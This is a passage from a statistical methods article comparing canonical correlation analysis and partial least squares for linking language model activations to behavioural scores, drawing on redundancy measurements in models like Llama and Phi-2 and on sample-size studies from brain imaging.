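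With several behaviours, perfect correlations appear with even fewer units. The p unit columns and q behaviour columns lie in the same n − 1 dimensions. If p + q is larger than n − 1, the spaces they span must overlap, and any score in the overlap can be produced exactly from either block. *Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* (2016) states that at least p + q − (n − 1) canonical correlations then equal 1. *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) adds that this happens whatever the true relationship between the blocks.

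For example, suppose the researcher reduced the activations to 996 components and kept the five behaviours. The 1,001 columns in total exceed 999 by two, so two canonical correlations would equal 1 whatever the data. *Finding the needle in high-dimensional haystack* (2018), a tutorial on CCA, requires more rows than columns in the larger block. That requirement is necessary but far from sufficient, since this example meets it.

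### How redundant language model activations are

In an early and much-cited paper, *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) measured redundancy in two small models, BERT and XLNet. They recorded the 9,984 units in each model's layer outputs over about 44,000 tokens, grouped units with similar activation patterns, and kept one random unit from each group. They then trained classifiers on the remaining units for a range of language tasks, and found they could discard 85% of BERT's units and 92% of XLNet's without lowering average accuracy. With a stricter cutoff, which required correlations within a group to average about 0.7 or more, about 95% of the groups lay within one layer or spanned only adjacent layers.

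The figures of 85% and 92% are weaker evidence of near-duplication than they seem, because they came from a looser cutoff that grouped units whose correlations averaged as little as 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 between two units raises the variance of their weights by only about 10%. The experiment showed that the tasks did not need most of the units, which is a weaker kind of redundancy than one unit being almost exactly predictable from the rest.

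Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, counted strongly correlated pairs of MLP neurons within the first, middle and last layers of two models as they answered yes-or-no questions. They found 907,352 pairs with an absolute correlation of at least 0.8 in Microsoft's Phi-2, but only 21,644 in Meta's Llama-2-7B. Phi-2 has 10,240 MLP neurons per layer and Llama-2-7B has 11,008, so these counts represent about 0.6% and 0.01% of the possible pairs within those layers. On average, a Phi-2 neuron was this strongly correlated with 59 others, and a Llama neuron with 1.3. Redundancy can differ greatly even between models of broadly similar size, so a researcher needs to measure it in the activations being studied.

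Counting pairs misses units that are predictable only from several others together. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer. For every token, each head computes a key, a list of numbers that helps determine how much later tokens draw on that token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a single other head predicted a median of 57% of the variance in a head's keys. The five best predictors together predicted 76% on average, and often more than 85% on mathematics problems. In the same model before training, one head predicted less than 5% of the variance in another's keys on average, so the redundancy comes from training, not the architecture.

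An R² of 0.76 corresponds to a variance inflation factor of about 4, which doubles a weight's standard error. This factor is much smaller than the 25 in the two-unit example. But the R² comes from only five heads. In a block containing all the units in a layer, the other units could predict each one better, which would raise the factor.

### Dominant directions and small eigenvalues

Other studies measure how evenly the variance is spread across principal components. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) uses the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where λ is the variance of each component. The ratio is 1 if one component has all the variance and equals the number of units if all components share it equally. In the final layer of GPT-2 small, which has 768 units, the ratio was 1.4, and two components held 90% of the variance. The ratio was 113 out of 512 in Pythia-70m and 19 out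 of 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B's middle layer, it was 1.02.

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) reports an effective rank of around 90% of the full width for residual streams and MLP outputs, and around 60% for attention outputs, in several model families. These figures may not contradict the participation ratio results, because the participation ratio squares the eigenvalues, so the largest ones dominate it. Effective rank uses their square roots, which gives the many small components much more influence. Wang and colleagues also removed rare activations of extreme size.

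The small eigenvalues matter most for the stability of CCA weights. A low participation ratio does not prove that units are redundant, because Quemy centred the activations without standardising them. One coordinate with a very large variance would also produce a low ratio, and the scale of a column does not affect CCA.

Wang and colleagues report a more useful quantity, the singular values of the centred activations, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. The standard error of a weight along each direction is inversely proportional to that direction's singular value. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, every singular value for the residual stream and the MLP output was more than 1% of the largest, so the standard error in the worst direction was less than 100 times that in the best. For attention outputs, only 74.7% of the singular values were above 1% of the largest,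 so the error in about a quarter of the directions was at least 100 times that in the best. This makes attention outputs a particularly poor choice for unadjusted CCA.

These measurements used individual tokens, and Wang and colleagues used 10 million of them. A block with one pooled row per prompt has far fewer rows, and its variance may be spread differently.

A concentrated spread makes it harder for PLS to fit noise. For normally distributed activations and a behaviour of pure noise, the correlation between the first PLS score and the behaviour is about 1/√(1 + n/PR), where n is the number of rows and PR is the participation ratio. With 1,000 rows, this is 0.90 for 4,096 uncorrelated units and 0.14 for a participation ratio of 19. Unadjusted CCA would reach 1 in both cases as long as the activation block contained 999 independent columns.

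Quemy's results suggest that the small components contain information of interest, so a researcher can't simply ignore them. All six models in the study needed 70% to 90% of the final layer's dimensions to keep perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, within 5% of its normal value. Removing the variation along GPT-2's two largest components barely worsened its predictions. Quemy also pushed GPT-2's activations the same distance along different directions, and the eight directions with the most variance changed the output about a fifth as much as random directions did.

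However, predicting every next token is much harder than predicting one behavioural score. In GPT-2's middle layer, six learned coordinates were enough to predict 72% of the variation in the model's uncertainty about the next token. Behaviour may therefore depend on only a few directions, and these may not be the ones with high variance. Running PCA before CCA is risky because it discards low-variance components.

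### Hallucination neurons

Redundancy makes it hard to establish which neurons are behind hallucination. A 2025 study reported that a very small set of MLP neurons could be used to detect and influence hallucinations. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model, using three sets of factual questions.

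They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions where all ten were right or all were wrong. They then trained a probe on 348,160 columns, one per MLP neuron, using an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to exactly zero. Statisticians have long known that this penalty tends to select somewhat arbitrarily among correlated columns. If two neurons carry the same signal, the probe can keep one and drop the other, and a slightly different sample can reverse the selection.

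The results from the probes for Gemma 3 4B matched this expectation. The probes selected between four and ten neurons per dataset. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the probe had left out. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because the largest correlation among that many unrelated, normally distributed columns would be about 0.15 with 1,000 rows and 0.45 with 100.

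Cavus and colleagues also refitted the probe on five bootstrap samples, which draw rows at random from the original data with replacement. For each pair of selections, they measured agreement by dividing the number of neurons in both by the number in either. The averages were 0.47, 0.69 and 0.45. Two sets of ten neurons with an agreement of 0.47 share about six. Bootstrap samples have many rows in common, so selections from independent samples would probably agree less.

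A further test replaced the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, which shares weight among correlated neurons. Only 0% to 25% of the neurons selected with L1 appeared in an equally large set of the L2 probe's top-ranked neurons. Correlated neurons would produce this low overlap, but so could having too few data rows for the number of neurons, because the two penalties then favour different solutions.

Changing the training data affected the probes' predictions less than it affected which neurons they used. A probe trained on web questions shared no neurons with one trained on biomedical questions, yet it detected hallucinations in the biomedical set with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.97 for the probe trained on that set. This resembles the two-unit example, where very different weights produced similar scores, although here the training data differed too.

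The evidence that these neurons influence hallucination is weak. Zeroing the nine neurons selected for trivia questions lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The reported significance test compares the selected neurons only with no intervention, so it does not rule out chance as the cause of the one percentage point difference between selected and random neurons.

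Cavus and colleagues also did not test directly whether other neurons could take the place of the selected ones, by replacing each selected neuron with its closest partner and measuring detection again. They propose a similar control for the intervention, using neurons from the correlated groups, but leave it for future work. The study used penalised probes rather than CCA, so it supports the argument about CCA weights only by analogy. CCA without adjustment would do worse on the same data, because it has no unique weights with 348,160 columns and at most a few thousand rows.

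## How stable the two methods are in simulations and large datasets

Researchers have tested both methods on survey answers, brain scans and simulated data. As the algebra predicts, CCA needs many more rows than PLS before two samples give similar weights when the columns of a block are highly correlated. But PLS weights can be similar in every sample and still be wrong, which is harder to notice. None of these tests used language model activations.

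### Measuring reproducibility

McIntosh applied both methods to four large datasets, two simulated and two from surveys. He treated each full dataset, which had between 3,605 and 11,669 rows, as the population. He then drew 500 random samples at each of five sizes, from 500 rows down to 20, and compared the results.

The comparison used two measures, both of which start by splitting the rows at random into halves. The train-test measure assesses the strength of a link by taking the singular vectors u and v from one half and computing u′Mv, where M is the other half's cross-block matrix (Rxy for PLS and Ω for CCA). If the pattern in the first half was only noise, this value will be close to zero on average. The split-half measure assesses the pattern itself by computing the absolute value of the cosine between corresponding singular vectors from the two halves, which ignores arbitrary changes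 of sign.

McIntosh repeated the split 500 times and divided the mean of the results by their standard deviation. McIntosh calls this ratio a z-score but describes it as a heuristic, and it is not a significance test. For the split-half measure, pure noise gives a ratio well above zero because the measure is an absolute cosine, which is never negative. The absolute cosine between two unrelated random directions in 50 dimensions averages 0.113 with a standard deviation of 0.085, a ratio of 1.34. In five dimensions, the ratio is 1.54. A split-half ratio of 2 is therefore weak evidence that a pattern is reproducible.

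The ratio also exaggerates differences between good results. Cosines that average 0.98 with a standard deviation of 0.01 give a ratio of 98. An average of 0.995 with a standard deviation of 0.001 gives 995, although both patterns are almost perfectly reproducible.

CCA and PLS differed only when the simulated data contained relationships. In a dataset with 10 columns in X, 5 in Y and no relationships, the split-half ratios for both methods fell between 1.3 and 1.6, about what random directions would give. The false positive rate for both was about 5%, as expected, at every sample size.

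### Survey answers and simulated variables

The surveys come from COSMO, a German project that tracked attitudes during the COVID-19 pandemic. In the first set, X contained six answers about the threat of the virus, and Y contained age, education and sex. The blocks were weakly linked, with a first canonical correlation of 0.21. In the second set, X contained six answers about resilience, and Y contained four about wellbeing. The columns within each block were more highly correlated than in the first set, and the first canonical correlation was 0.56.

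The other simulated dataset had 50 columns in X, 4 in Y, and two true links between them, with correlations of about 0.45 and 0.32. The X columns were so redundant that seven principal components accounted for 98% of their variance. The table gives the split-half ratio for the first X vector in each dataset.

| Dataset | Rows | PLS | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey, weak links | 500 | 5.17 | 3.40 |
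| | 100 | 2.65 | 1.71 |
| Second survey, strong links | 500 | 134.53 | 27.55 |
| | 100 | 29.05 | 4.72 |
| | 50 | 14.38 | 2.21 |
| Simulation, 50 redundant columns | 500 | 16.86 | 3.99 |
| | 250 | 8.14 | 2.10 |
| | 100 | 3.31 | not possible |

In the simulation with 250 rows, PLS reached 8.14 and CCA reached 2.10, not far above the 1.34 for random directions. Each half of the data had 125 rows for 54 columns, or 2.3 samples per feature. With 100 rows, each half had 50, too few for CCA to run on the 50 columns of X.

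With 250 rows, CCA still detected the links about as often as PLS did. A researcher with a sample this size could therefore find a significant link but publish weights that the next sample would not reproduce. Very large samples can also mislead, because they make trivial links significant. In the second survey, four CCA components were significant in permutation tests, which compare a result with results from shuffled rows, but only two were reproducible.

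The close match between CCA loadings and PLS weights described earlier (a cosine of 0.99, against 0.40 for the singular vectors) came from all 10,000 simulated rows. Loadings can still be unreliable in a small sample, as in the second survey, where they lost reproducibility. McIntosh also ran PCA on X first, which removed most of the difference between the two methods in this simulation.

The CCA results in the table probably understate how unstable the weights are. McIntosh compared the singular vectors of Ω, which are in whitened coordinates. Converting them to weights means dividing by each component's standard deviation. In the simulation, the first seven components had an average variance of about 7, and the other 43 averaged about 0.02. The conversion would therefore enlarge errors along a typical small component about 17 times as much as errors along a typical large one. The true links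 involved only the first six components, so any weight on the 43 small components would be noise.

The train-test measure for CCA has the same problem. McIntosh whitened the second half of the data using that half's own correlations, so the vectors from the first half corresponded to somewhat different weights on the original columns. The measure therefore does not show how well a fixed set of CCA weights would work on new cases.

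### How many rows CCA needs

McIntosh's datasets had few columns and fixed relationships. Helmer and colleagues varied both in a simulation where they knew the correct weights, which let them measure accuracy as well as stability. Each simulated population was built as follows:

1. Give the principal components of each block variances that fall off as a power law. If the power is 1, for example, the tenth component has a tenth of the variance of the first.
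2. Choose random weights for each block, and keep them only if their score has at least half the variance of an average component.
3. Set the true correlation between the two scores, for example to 0.3, with no other link between the blocks.
4. Combine these choices into one covariance matrix and draw normally distributed rows from it.

The team then ran CCA and PLS on samples of different sizes. They considered a sample large enough if it gave a 90% chance of detecting the link and errors of at most 10% in the correlation, weights, scores and loadings. The error in the weights was one minus the absolute cosine between the estimated and true weights, so a 10% error means an absolute cosine of 0.9.

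With a true correlation of 0.3, CCA needed about 50 samples per feature. Helmer and colleagues found that brain-behaviour studies typically have about five. In an example with 100 features in each block, PLS needed even more samples than CCA to get close to the true weights.

The number of samples per feature was a good guide for CCA across block sizes, even when the two blocks differed in size. It worked less well for PLS. The PLS results were more consistent across block sizes when the team divided the number of samples by the number of features raised to the power 1.5. On that scale, doubling the number of features requires about 2.8 times as many samples.

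A short calculation helps to explain the figure of 50. CCA picks the weights that fit the sample best, so it also fits some of the noise. Let r be the true correlation and s the number of samples per feature. When s is large, the squared correlation in the sample exceeds r² by about (1 − r²)/s. To keep the sample correlation within 10% of the true one, this excess must be at most 0.21r², which gives

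s ≈ (1 − r²) / (0.21r²).

The result is 14 for r = 0.5, 48 for r = 0.3 and about 470 for r = 0.1. This covers only one of the team's five criteria, but it shows why weak correlations need so many more rows.

When s is smaller, a more exact formula comes from random matrix theory, the mathematics of large tables of random numbers. The next table shows the expected first canonical correlation in a sample when both blocks are large and have the same number of columns.

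| Samples per feature | No true link | True correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

With five samples per feature, the estimated canonical correlation is about 0.60 whether the true correlation is 0.3 or zero. A published canonical correlation of 0.60 may therefore reflect the size of the study more than the strength of the link.

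Published results fit this pattern. Helmer and colleagues collected 100 CCA results from 31 papers on brain imaging and behaviour, most of them with fewer than 10 samples per feature. The number of samples per feature alone predicted the reported correlations with an R² of 0.83, even though the papers used different people, scans and behavioural measures. The links could still be real, since the results were compatible with true correlations anywhere from 0 to about 0.5, but the reported correlations could not narrow that range much. Some reported correlations may also be too high because researchers tried several analyses and published the strongest.

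Cross-validation avoids this inflation by estimating the weights on some cases and measuring the correlation on others. But in the simulations, cross-validated correlations were too low by about as much as ordinary ones were too high, because weights estimated from few cases are inaccurate. When the two correlations are far apart, the sample is too small.

### One thousand people and twenty thousand

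Helmer and colleagues next looked for the same effects in two large collections of brain scans and behavioural data: the Human Connectome Project, with about 1,000 people, and the UK Biobank, with 20,000. They reduced each block to 100 principal components, giving 200 columns in total. They then repeatedly drew two non-overlapping groups of people and compared the weights estimated from each group.

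The largest possible groups contained about 500 people each in the Human Connectome Project, or 2.5 samples per feature, and 10,000 each in the UK Biobank, or 50 samples per feature. In the Human Connectome Project, the CCA weights from the two groups were still quite different, and the PLS weights were moderately similar. In the UK Biobank, both methods reached a similarity close to 1. The ordinary and cross-validated correlations also converged in the UK Biobank, at about 0.5 for CCA, but remained far apart in the Human Connectome Project.

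The rule from the simulations therefore held reasonably well for real data that were not normally distributed. But the test used principal components, so it does not show that 50 samples per feature would be enough for thousands of redundant columns. The correlation in the UK Biobank was also higher than 0.3, which made the weights easier to estimate.

### Stable PLS weights can be wrong

In the simulations with few rows, CCA weights from independent samples showed almost no similarity. PLS weights were often similar to one another but far from the true PLS weights, which Helmer and colleagues attributed to a bias towards the first principal component of the block. PLS loadings were even more misleading, because they were extremely stable in samples where their error was still high.

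In a small sample, PLS weights can be pulled towards the first principal component because their sampling error, as shown earlier for one behaviour, is largest along the components with the most variance. When this error is larger than the signal, the weights from different samples agree because their errors point the same way.

This small-sample pull adds to the built-in tendency of PLS to favour high-variance directions, which shapes the true PLS weights and would remain with unlimited data. In the UK Biobank, PLS weights still resembled the first component much more than CCA weights did, even though the weights had become stable across groups of 10,000 people. The resemblance there may mostly reflect this built-in tendency.

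*Static and dynamic fMRI-derived functional connectomes represent largely similar information* (Matkovič, Anticevic and colleagues, 2023) tests whether the behaviour weights and loadings also resemble the first principal component of behaviour. It uses data from about 1,000 people in the Human Connectome Project, including 58 behavioural measures, and reduces each block to 20 components. For PLS, the correlation with the first principal component was about 0.80 for the weights and about 1.00 for the loadings. For CCA, it was 0.10 to 0.25 for the weights and 0.60 to 0.75 for the loadings.

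The study also shows that such stability can easily be mistaken for replication. Matkovič and colleagues calculated brain connectivity in five ways and ran PLS on each version. The behaviour loadings from any two versions correlated above 0.91. But when the team applied the PLS weights to people left out of the fit, the brain and behaviour scores correlated at only 0 to 0.05. Matkovič and colleagues suggest that the five analyses agreed because they all found the main pattern within the behavioural data, so their agreement is little evidence of a link to the brain.

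PLS's pull towards the first principal component complicates McIntosh's comparison, which counts a high split-half ratio in favour of PLS. In the simulation with 50 columns, the first true link ran through the first two principal components, so the pull took PLS in roughly the right direction. PLS would probably have looked less accurate if the link had involved only low-variance components. The pull may also have affected the second survey, where the split-half ratio for the first PLS vector of X was still 2.17 after McIntosh shuffled the rows of Y, compared with about 1.5 for random directions in six dimensions.

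In language models, PLS weights could be pulled very strongly toward the first principal component. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B, Quemy found a participation ratio of 1.02, which implies that one component held about 99% of the variance. If a researcher ran PLS on centred activations with this spread and a behaviour that was pure noise, the weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.99 with the first component. A second sample would give almost the same weights, and so would a different behaviour unless its link to the activations was strong enough to outweigh the sampling error.

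Standardising the units would help if a few coordinates with huge values produced the dominant component, but it would help less if thousands of units shared one signal. A researcher can check for the problem by computing the cosine between the PLS weights and the first component. If the cosine is high, stability alone is no evidence for the weights, though they may still be correct because behaviour may depend on that component.

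### The choice of behavioural measures

Stability also depends on what is in the behaviour block. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability test of canonical correlation analysis for studying brain‐behavior relationships*, studied 936 healthy young adults with 78 personal measures each, from memory tests to childhood experiences. They split the group into random halves of 468 people, repeated this 1,000 times, and ran CCA on each half. When they reduced the grey-matter volumes and the personal measures to 50 components each, the brain loadings from the two halves correlated at about 0.84 on average.

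Three of the 78 measures (gender, height and weight) accounted for most of this stability. Without them, the average correlation between the halves' loadings fell to about 0.32, and in some pairs it was close to zero. The first canonical correlation fell from about 0.89 to 0.65. CCA had been finding a stable link between the brain and body size or sex, which probably wouldn't interest a researcher studying cognition. A language model study could have the same problem if the behaviour block included answer length.

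Yang and colleagues describe 0.65 as a moderate correlation, but two unrelated blocks with 50 columns each and 468 rows would give a correlation of about 0.60. The true correlation without the three measures was therefore much weaker than 0.65, probably no more than about 0.5. This explains some of the instability that they attribute to moderate correlations.

The paper's way of counting columns also makes its samples look larger than they were. Its subject-to-variable ratio divides the number of people by the number of brain components alone, which gives 9.4 here. Counting both blocks gives 4.7 samples per feature. When Yang and colleagues reduced the brain data to 10 components, their ratio rose to 46.8, but the results without the three measures were still unstable. The data still included 50 components of personal measures, so there were only 7.8 samples per feature. The instability is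 therefore consistent with needing about 50 samples per feature.

CCA can also give a correlation that is stable but wrong. As Yang and colleagues kept more brain components, the canonical correlations in the two halves of the data became more similar, because both approached 1 as CCA had more columns with which to fit noise. The loadings became less similar.

Nakua and colleagues had far more data per feature, with more than 115 samples for each one in both analyses. They measured the thickness of 68 brain regions in more than 9,000 children aged 9 to 11, and related it first to seven cognitive test scores and then to 11 scores for symptoms reported by parents. With the cognitive tests, both methods found a reproducible first component, and its weights typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 between random halves of the data. With the symptom scores, neither method found a reproducible first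 component, and the correlations between halves were centred on zero.

The number of children and the brain measures were almost the same in both analyses, so the difference must come from the behavioural scores. One reason is that the brain measures were linked more weakly to symptoms than to cognitive tests. The first canonical correlation for symptoms was 0.13, and unrelated blocks of that size would give about 0.12. For the cognitive tests it was 0.21, and unrelated blocks would give about 0.11. The estimate of fifty samples per feature assumes a true correlation of 0.3, and both links were weaker than that.

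Nakua and colleagues also point to the distribution of the symptom scores, since most children scored at or near zero. They doubt that redundancy within the behaviour block was the cause, because the cognitive scores were even more strongly correlated with one another. To test whether the healthy majority was masking a link, they repeated the analysis on 1,016 children with more severe symptoms. The canonical correlation rose to 0.33, but the component was neither significant nor reproducible. Noise explains the rise, because unrelated blocks with so few rows would give a correlation of about 0.34.

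Scores for language models could easily have the same skewed shape. If a model refuses only 2% of prompts, then 98% of the rows have the same refusal score, and the estimated link between activations and refusal depends on the few remaining rows. Adding prompts that produce more varied behaviour may help more than adding ordinary ones, but it would also change the population that the result describes.

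### What the rule implies for activations

If the true correlation is 0.3, CCA would need about 50 samples per feature, or about 205,000 rows for the 4,101 columns of the running example. Replacing the units with 100 principal components would leave 105 columns, and CCA would then need about 5,250 rows. For a true correlation of 0.5, the approximation above gives about 59,000 rows with the original units and 1,500 with the principal components.

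These numbers are extrapolations, especially the larger ones. Most of the simulations by Helmer and colleagues used normally distributed data with a single link and between 2 and 64 columns in each block. The component variances also covered a narrower range than they may in activations. With 64 columns and a power of 1, the last component has 1/64 of the variance of the first. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where Wang and colleagues found singular values above 1% of the largest, the smallest variances could be close to 1/10,000 of the largest. Estimating weights on individual units could then take more than 50 samples per feature, because the errors in these weights grow as the smallest variances shrink.

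The smaller figure is easier to check. With one behaviour and p uncorrelated, rescaled components, the cosine between the estimated and true CCA weights is about

1 / √(1 + p(1 − r²)/(nr²)),

where n is the number of rows. For 100 components and a true correlation of 0.3, the cosine is 0.92 with 5,250 rows, just inside the 10% limit. With the 1,000 prompts of the running example, it is 0.71, and the weights from two independent samples would have a cosine of only about 0.5 with each other.

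The first canonical correlation would also be hard to interpret with 1,000 prompts, 100 components and all five behaviours. Noise alone would produce a value of about 0.36, and a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.44.

Brain researchers can rarely scan 5,000 people, but running a language model on 5,000 prompts takes fairly little compute, so many studies could use the smaller design. The rows have to be independent, however. Taking 205 tokens from each of 1,000 prompts would give 205,000 rows, but tokens from the same prompt are not independent because they share a topic, a style and often a single behavioural score. Paraphrases of one question are not independent either.

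There is no equally simple figure for PLS. If the power of 1.5 held far beyond the simulations, going from 128 columns to 4,101 would multiply the rows needed by about 180, compared with 32 for CCA. PLS might need fewer rows if most of the variance in the activations lies in a few components and the behaviour depends on them. If the behaviour depends on low-variance components, PLS may need a very large sample before its weights stop pointing towards the high-variance ones.

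## Does PCA before CCA solve the problem?

Running PCA on the activations and then CCA on a few of the components usually makes the weights more stable. It does this by discarding the directions in which the activations vary least, so it only helps if the link to behaviour lies in the directions that remain. The sample must also be large enough to identify those directions reliably. SVCCA uses the same two steps to compare two sets of activations.

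### The procedure

Suppose a researcher divides the 1,000 prompts of the running example into 800 training rows and 200 test rows. The analysis then goes as follows:

1. Standardise each unit, using averages and standard deviations from the training rows.
2. Run PCA on the training rows and keep the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Put them side by side in a matrix E, with one row per unit and k columns.
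3. Compute the component scores, T = XE.
4. Run CCA on T and Y to get weights c for the components and b for the behaviours.
5. Map the component weights back to the units with a = Ec.
6. Apply the same averages, standard deviations and weights to the test rows, without refitting anything.

Step 5 is exact, because Tc = (XE)c = X(Ec). With one behaviour, the weights that come out of it are proportional to

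e₁(e₁′r)/λ₁ + e₂(e₂′r)/λ₂ + … + eₖ(eₖ′r)/λₖ.

Ordinary CCA has the same sum but continues to the last eigenvalue. PCA removes the terms divided by the smallest eigenvalues, where sampling error is largest.

PCA before CCA helps only when the researcher drops some components. If they keep every component, E is only a rotation, and CCA gives the same scores and mapped-back weights as it would without PCA.

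In the earlier example of two units with a correlation of 0.98, keeping only the first component gives both units a weight of about 0.25 in both samples. This doesn't show that the units matter equally, because the procedure would return about 0.25 for each unit in every sample even if the behaviour depended only on unit A, with true weights of 0.50 and 0.

### Seven components in place of fifty columns

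McIntosh tried PCA first on the simulated dataset with 50 redundant columns in X, replacing them with seven principal components that accounted for 98% of their variance. CCA and PLS then gave nearly identical results. In the full dataset of 10,000 rows, the first singular value was 0.4480 for CCA and 0.4478 for PLS, and the second was 0.3321 for CCA and 0.3306 for PLS.

CCA and PLS agree here because McIntosh standardised the component scores, which left nothing in X for CCA to whiten, and because the four columns of Y happened to be almost uncorrelated. The PLS result changed much more than the CCA result, since the first singular value from PLS had been 1.345 with the original columns. Correlated behavioural scores, such as hedging and stated confidence, would make the two methods give different results unless the researcher also ran PCA on Y.

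The next table gives the split-half ratio, the measure of reproducibility from the previous section, for the first X vector. Random directions give a ratio of about 1.34 with 50 columns and 1.47 with seven.

| Rows | CCA, 50 columns | CCA, 7 components | PLS, 50 columns | PLS, 7 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.99 | 7.53 | 16.86 | 5.93 |
| 250 | 2.10 | 4.59 | 8.14 | 3.70 |
| 100 | not possible | 2.35 | 3.31 | 2.26 |
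| 50 | not possible | 1.69 | 2.19 | 1.77 |

After PCA, CCA became more reproducible and could now run on small samples, although its results with 50 rows were close to random. PLS became less reproducible, because standardising the components removes its bias towards high-variance directions, which had been making its weights agree across samples.

Dropping the other 43 principal components seems to have removed no real signal. The first canonical correlation in the full dataset fell from 0.4517 to 0.4480, which lowered its square by 0.0033. With 10,000 rows, 43 columns of pure noise would raise the square by about 0.0034, so the lost correlation was probably all overfitting. The simulation contained only two links, and a third CCA component that had been significant no longer was.

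However, this was an easy case for PCA. McIntosh built the simulation so that both links ran through the first six components, and kept seven to be sure of including them. A researcher with real activations can't choose the number of components this way. The test may also have missed some instability, because McIntosh seems to have run PCA once on each subsample before splitting it in half. If so, both halves shared the same components, and the test didn't measure any error in them.

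### Do the components have to be stable?

McIntosh warns that the method is valid only if the PCA structure is stable. In a supplement, McIntosh tested this stability by comparing components from small samples with those from the full dataset, using the same kind of ratio. In the 50-column simulation, where the eigenvalues fall steeply, the first component had a ratio of 23.8 with 100 rows. In a 15-column simulation with flatter eigenvalues, the ratio was only 2.4, compared with about 1.4 for random directions. Even with 500 rows, it reached only 4.5.

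These ratios measure whether each component is stable by itself, which is stricter than CCA requires. For example, PCA can return a component with the signs of all its weights reversed. McIntosh found that without a correction for this, the ratio for the second component fell to almost zero at every sample size. But when a component is reversed, CCA also reverses the weight it gives that component, so the mapped-back weights stay the same.

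The same is true of any mixing among the components that the researcher keeps. Suppose a second analysis finds the same retained subspace, but with its components rotated by a k × k matrix Q. The component scores become TQ, CCA gives them the weights Q′c, and mapping back gives

(EQ)(Q′c) = Ec.

For example, suppose a behaviour depends only on the first of two components, e₁ and e₂, and their variances are almost equal. PCA on one sample might return e₁ and e₂ themselves, and CCA would give them weights in the ratio 1 to 0. PCA on another sample might return (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2, and CCA would give them about equal weights. The two sets of component weights are very different, but both map back to e₁.

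*Canonical correlation analysis of high-dimensional data with very small sample support* proves the corresponding result for the correlations. The eigenvalues cancel in the whitened cross-block matrix for the component scores, so the canonical correlations depend only on the spaces that the two sets of retained scores span.

So the stability of the individual components matters only if someone uses them individually or applies them to a different population. A paper would be using them individually if it called the third component a "refusal axis", as would a researcher who kept the second and fifth components but dropped the third. McIntosh's example of a different population is applying a structure found in healthy people to patients. The equivalent for a language model would be fitting PCA on everyday chat and using it on jailbreak attempts.

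### The gap at the cutoff

The retained subspace can still vary between samples, and how much depends on the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. The Davis–Kahan theorem gives a limit. Let R be the population correlation matrix of the units, R̂ its estimate from the sample, and θ the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces. In the form given in *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025), the theorem states that

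sin θ ≤ 2‖R̂ − R‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁).

Here ‖R̂ − R‖ is the largest error in the variance of any score whose weights have length 1. The original theorem used a mixture of sample and population eigenvalues, but Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, showed that a gap between the population eigenvalues is enough. For a single component, the denominator is the gap between its eigenvalue and the nearest other eigenvalue.

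Suppose the first three eigenvalues are 10, 9.9 and 1, and the error is 0.5. If the researcher keeps two components, the gap is 8.9 and the sine is at most 0.11, an angle of about 6 degrees. If the researcher keeps only the first, the gap is 0.1 and the limit is 10, which is uninformative because a sine never exceeds 1. The subspace spanned by the two components is therefore stable, although the individual components may not be.

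The eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix may have no clear gap near the number of components we want to keep. If the variance of component j is proportional to 1/j, the gap between the 100th and 101st eigenvalues is about 0.01% of the largest eigenvalue. With 1,000 rows, the error in the largest eigenvalue alone is about 450 times as big as that gap, so the theorem gives no guarantee here.

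The actual damage may be much smaller, because the theorem covers the worst case. A standard approximation for normally distributed data, applied to 4,096 units with this pattern of variances, suggests that the tenth component would still lie almost entirely inside the estimated subspace, with a cosine of about 0.98. Chance would largely determine which directions near the hundredth component are kept, but this only affects the CCA result if those directions are related to the behaviour. A researcher can check for this effect by running the whole procedure separately on each half of the training rows and comparing the mapped-back weights.

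### Signals that PCA throws away

A more serious problem is that a perfectly stable subspace may leave out the activity most strongly linked to behaviour. For example, two units might again correlate at 0.98, but have correlations of 0.17 and 0.03 with a behaviour. Their sum would have 99% of the variance but a correlation of only 0.10 with the behaviour, while their difference would have 1% of the variance and a correlation of 0.70. PCA with a 95% variance threshold would keep the sum and drop the difference.

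CCA on both units reaches a correlation of 0.71, using weights of 3.55 and −3.45. PLS reaches 0.15, and PCA followed by CCA on the first component reaches 0.10. These are population values, so more data would not remove the difference.

CCA would not need a large sample here. If a component has variance λ and correlation ρ with a standardised behaviour, its true least-squares weight is ρ/√λ. The standard error of that weight is σ/√(nλ), where n is the number of rows and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Both grow as λ shrinks, but their ratio, ρ√n/σ, does not depend on λ. With 100 rows, the weight on the difference would be about ten times its standard error. A low-variance component makes the CCA weights unstable when it has little or no relation to the behaviour, and its variance does not show whether it is related.

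Brain scanners are noisy, which gives some reason to distrust low-variance components in brain imaging. Helmer and colleagues argue that a direction with very little variance might be impossible to distinguish from noise. This argument is weaker for language models, because a program computes the activations exactly, apart from rounding. Quemy found that removing GPT-2's two largest components did little harm to its predictions, which also suggests that variance is a poor guide to what a model uses.

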